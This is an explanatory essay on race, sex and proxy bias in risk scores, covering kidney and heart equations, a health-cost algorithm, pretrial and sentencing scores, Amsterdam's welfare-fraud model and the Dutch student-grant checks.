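Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product, and entering the result into an equation. From 2009 the standard American equation used creatinine, age, sex and race. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine than others with the same directly measured kidney function.

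Suppose the equation estimates a patient's kidney function at 18 before the race adjustment. If she is Black, the adjustment raises the estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so she would have to wait for her kidneys to get worse, while a white woman of the same age with the same blood test could start right away.

In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared estimates from three equations with direct measurements. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

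| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term struck out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term from the old kidney function equation left the other weights unchanged, so the error fell entirely on Black patients. Refitting the equation without race spread the error over both groups. The new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in everyone else, which is expected when a model omits race but race still predicts kidney function at a given creatinine level.

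Hospitals widely adopted the 2021 equation, and the American transplant network told them to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old one. By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had received credit, averaging about two years, according to the Associated Press. A lower estimate of kidney function doesn't always help a patient, because doctors withhold or reduce some drugs when kidney function is poor.

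Inker and colleagues also tested equations that added cystatin C, a second substance in the blood. These equations did not use race, yet they were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between racial groups. Race had partly been a proxy for whatever makes creatinine differ between people whose kidneys work equally well, and a second blood test measures some of that directly.

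The heart equations are harder to interpret. Since 2013, American doctors had estimated the risk of a heart attack or stroke with separate formulas for Black and white patients. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT, which leaves race out. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that PREVENT would move about half of American adults into a lower risk category and almost nobody into a higher one. About 14 million fewer people would be taking or eligible for statins, and the change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

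Removing race does not explain all of this, because PREVENT also uses newer patient records and adds kidney function, and the old formulas were known to overstate risk. A fair test of removal has to keep everything else the same.

### When the gain from including race is small

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*, using records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The model without race missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. The model with race missed 9.2% and 7.9%. Including race shrank the gap from 8.9 points to 1.3, but mostly because the model did worse for white patients.

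Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans develop diabetes at lower body weights than white Americans do, so a rule based on age and weight alone understates their risk and screens too few of them.

Including race in a model can also help correct for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, found that a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black people than for white people. One likely reason is that cancers among Black people's relatives more often went undiagnosed or unrecorded. A model without race treats "no family history" as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. When the researchers adjusted the model for race, it flagged more Black people as high-risk.

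Including race in a disease risk model can improve calibration but benefit patients little. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues examined heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Models without race gave inaccurate risk estimates for some groups, but most patients would get the same treatment whether or not race was included. The others were close to the treatment cutoff, where treating and not treating are almost equally good.

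Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects and cost are worth bearing for anyone with a risk above 7.5%. A patient has a true risk of 8.5%, but a blind model puts it at 7%, so she goes without. The drug would have lowered her risk by 8.5 ÷ 4 = 2.125 percentage points. Its benefits and drawbacks are equal at the cutoff, so the drawbacks are equivalent to 7.5 ÷ 4 = 1.875 points of risk. Her net loss is therefore 0.25 points, equivalent to 25 heart attacks among 10,000 patients like her.

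That is a small loss per person, and a doctor who worries that race-based formulas encourage people to think of races as biologically different might accept it. The argument is weaker when the blind model's estimate is far from the patient's true risk. If the same patient's true risk were 15%, she would lose 1.875 points, more than seven times as much.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

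All these comparisons assume that the model predicts the right outcome. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that did not use race but still underestimated Black patients' needs. American health systems used it to choose patients with complex conditions for extra help, such as more time with nurses. The score predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year.

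At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. Black patients at that cutoff had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Yet the score was about right as a prediction of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Swisher describes the flaw as treating past spending as a proxy for need.

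Deleting more features can't repair a health score that is trained to predict spending. Suppose equally ill patients cost $8,000 a year in group A and $10,000 in group B. The better a model predicts cost, the closer its scores come to those two figures. An analyst could delete features that reveal the difference, such as past bills and the number of appointments, but those features also show who is ill. If she deleted every feature, all patients would get the same score, which would close the gap but make the score useless for finding sick patients. Whatever she keeps, the model is still fitted to spending, so it gives the most weight to conditions on which people spend money.

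Adding race would make matters worse, because the model could then subtract the $2,000 from group A directly. Fitting the model with race and then averaging over race would help only if the remaining features measured illness equally well in both groups. They probably don't, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on record.

Changing the target did narrow the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The score's manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

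In 2024 the US health department extended its non-discrimination rules to software that supports decisions about patients, but Swisher notes that the department declined to cover proxy discrimination explicitly. A hospital that checked the cost score's inputs only for race and close substitutes for race would have found little wrong with the score.

### Sex and race in reoffending scores

Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial and how to supervise people afterwards. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate their risk. Suppose that 80% of people with a particular record are men, and that 60% of the men and 45% of the women are rearrested. A model that ignores sex predicts 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57% for everyone, which is 12 points too high for the women and 3 points too low for the men. If the court counts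 anyone above 50% as high-risk, it will count all of these women as high-risk, although their actual rate is 45%.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) tested a risk score for federal offenders in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*. The score ranked offenders by their risk of rearrest about equally well within each sex, but it overestimated how often women would be rearrested. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) similarly report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Florida reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score.

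Averaging sex out of the model wouldn't correct the error, just as it wouldn't for women's credit risk. Correcting it requires a score that uses sex, or a separate scale for women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to consider a score that took gender into account, reasoning that this made the score more accurate. The objection is that a man could then be imprisoned when a woman with an identical record would not be. People who accept different treatment by sex in car insurance may not accept it in sentencing.

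With race, people usually worry about the reverse, that a race-blind score will still carry over a penalty. Commonly used pretrial algorithms leave out race, and many also omit education and employment. In a 2020 article on equal protection, Yang and Dobbie used pretrial cases from New York City to show that these algorithms still contained substantial proxy effects, because the remaining inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with race. Eliminating these effects by deleting inputs would mean dropping nearly every useful one, which they consider infeasible.

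They tested the two alternatives that the Federal Reserve's staff had tried on credit scores: fitting the model with race included and then neutralising race, and fitting the model only on white people's records. Neither had changed Black borrowers' credit scores much, but in New York both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants that the algorithm would detain, compared with the usual blind versions. Proxies for race evidently mattered more in these pretrial models than in a 19-feature credit score.

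Neither method corrects errors in the outcome. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts rearrest will reflect some of the difference through prior arrests, even with race neutralised. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe how policing software can make such errors worse. The software sends more officers to areas with past crime, the officers record more crime there, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. This can happen even when the starting data are random.

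### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair model, and journalists obtained enough material to check the results. The model, Smart Check, was meant to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants find nothing wrong.

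According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It kept 15 features, including applicants' assets, their previous benefits and how many addresses they had on file. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had pressed the city to use fewer variables and to remove age. The council still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

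The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model by several measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
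|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch ones by the first three measures and better by the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as warranting investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as badly as people with Western ones, and men 14% worse than women.

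A gap remained after the city removed nationality and the proxies it could think of. We can't tell from the trial whether removal narrowed the gap, because nobody published results for a version that included nationality.

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records deserved investigation, or half overall. In the standard form of this technique, the analyst gives each Western case that deserved investigation a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and each such non-Western case a weight of 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. She swaps the two weights for cases that didn't deserve investigation. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 50%, so a feature that predicted investigations only because it revealed nationality no longer helps the model. The method requires nationality during training, but the model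 doesn't need it to score applicants.

In tests, this made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the error rate among flagged people differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic could still be unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

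The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of flags, but the low cutoff doesn't obviously explain why the gaps reversed.

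Chance may explain part of the difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% relative difference would be about 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. If it wrongly flagged 25%, the difference would be about 5 points, with a standard error of about 2, which is harder to attribute to chance. A pilot of this size could detect a large bias, but it could not confirm that a small one had been eliminated.

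In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, saying he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. Its manager had wanted another year of testing. The city's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still gives the findings from before the pilot, that it was more accurate than staff and less biased on almost all sensitive characteristics.

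Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals, and nobody had tried to correct that bias.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch student-grant checks involved a much simpler rule and far more people. Students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the education agency, DUO, gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Staff then chose students from the list to investigate, usually with a home visit.

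DUO could show that the score did not use origin. In 2019, after a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of mostly migrant families, DUO checked whether its own score discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, found no sign that DUO had looked into indirect discrimination. Journalists looked into it in 2023, and lawyers told them that 367 of their 376 clients in these cases had a migration background.

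The auditors first tested whether the three criteria predicted misuse, using two random samples of students whom DUO had checked regardless of score (387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017). A follow-up, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), used national statistics on origin to measure how each criterion affected students with a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. These students made up 22% of grant recipients in 2014.

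| Criterion | Share with a non-European background, 2014 | Effect on their scores | Support in the random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of education | 63% at the lowest vocational levels, 13% at university | Raised | In 2014 but not in 2017 |
| Distance from parents | Over 40% within 1 km, 11% beyond 50 km | Raised | For some distances |
| Age | 43% of those aged 25–50, much lower among younger students | Lowered | None |

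Age had the least support as a predictor, but it was the only criterion that favoured these students, because they were older on average and the score treated youth as a risk. Dropping age alone would probably have widened the gap. The samples were also small and, with misuse rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, contained only about 25 cases between them, so they could easily have missed a modest link with age or education. The government later accepted, in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), that education type had not been a justified criterion.

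Overall, the score rated students with a non-European background as high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected students for a check, and this step had a larger effect. In 2014 they chose students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and 5.5 times as often among those already rated high-risk. In 2019 the score rated students with a non-European background as high-risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin (0.9 times the rate), but staff still chose them 3.6 times as often.

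Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The officials had instructions to look for students registered with relatives or close to their parents, and to skip student houses. Distance from parents therefore counted twice, first in the risk score and again when officials chose whom to visit. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had a risk score 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit, so an audit of the score alone would have missed most of the disparity.

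In 2014 about 39% of targeted checks found misuse, compared with 3.6% of random ones. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be picked but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing, which implies that visits to them found misuse more often. By Becker's profit test, that would suggest DUO was checking them too little. But such averages can mislead, as the earlier example of two lenders showed, and the visits themselves may have been biased. The auditors conclude that the data can't show whether these students misused the grant more often.

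They could measure the disparity only because the national statistics office supplied figures on origin for groups of students. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a method for auditors who lack such data. It sorts people into clusters by their features and looks for clusters that the model treats very differently. Among 214,599 students in 2014, it found three:

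| Cluster | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students, mostly living far away | 3% | 10% |

The clusters correlate with origin, but the method used only the score's own three criteria, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near home scored highest. The last column still required the official figures. Without them, an auditor would know which students to worry about but not whether they belonged to a protected group.

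The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That October a Dutch court rejected the evidence from one home visit because of how DUO had selected the student. The education minister then announced, in the Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, that the state would reverse every fine and repayment from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. This was expected to cover 10,000 students. He acknowledged that some people who had deliberately misused the grant would also get their money back. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the compensation plan at €61 million.

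DUO has since chosen students at random, exempting a few vulnerable groups. Random selection uses no features, so it has no proxies, and differences in who gets picked are due to chance. At the 2014 rates, though, finding 100 cases of misuse takes about 2,800 random checks, compared with about 260 targeted ones. DUO would investigate about 2,700 students who had done nothing wrong, compared with 160 under the old system, but those investigations would fall evenly across groups.
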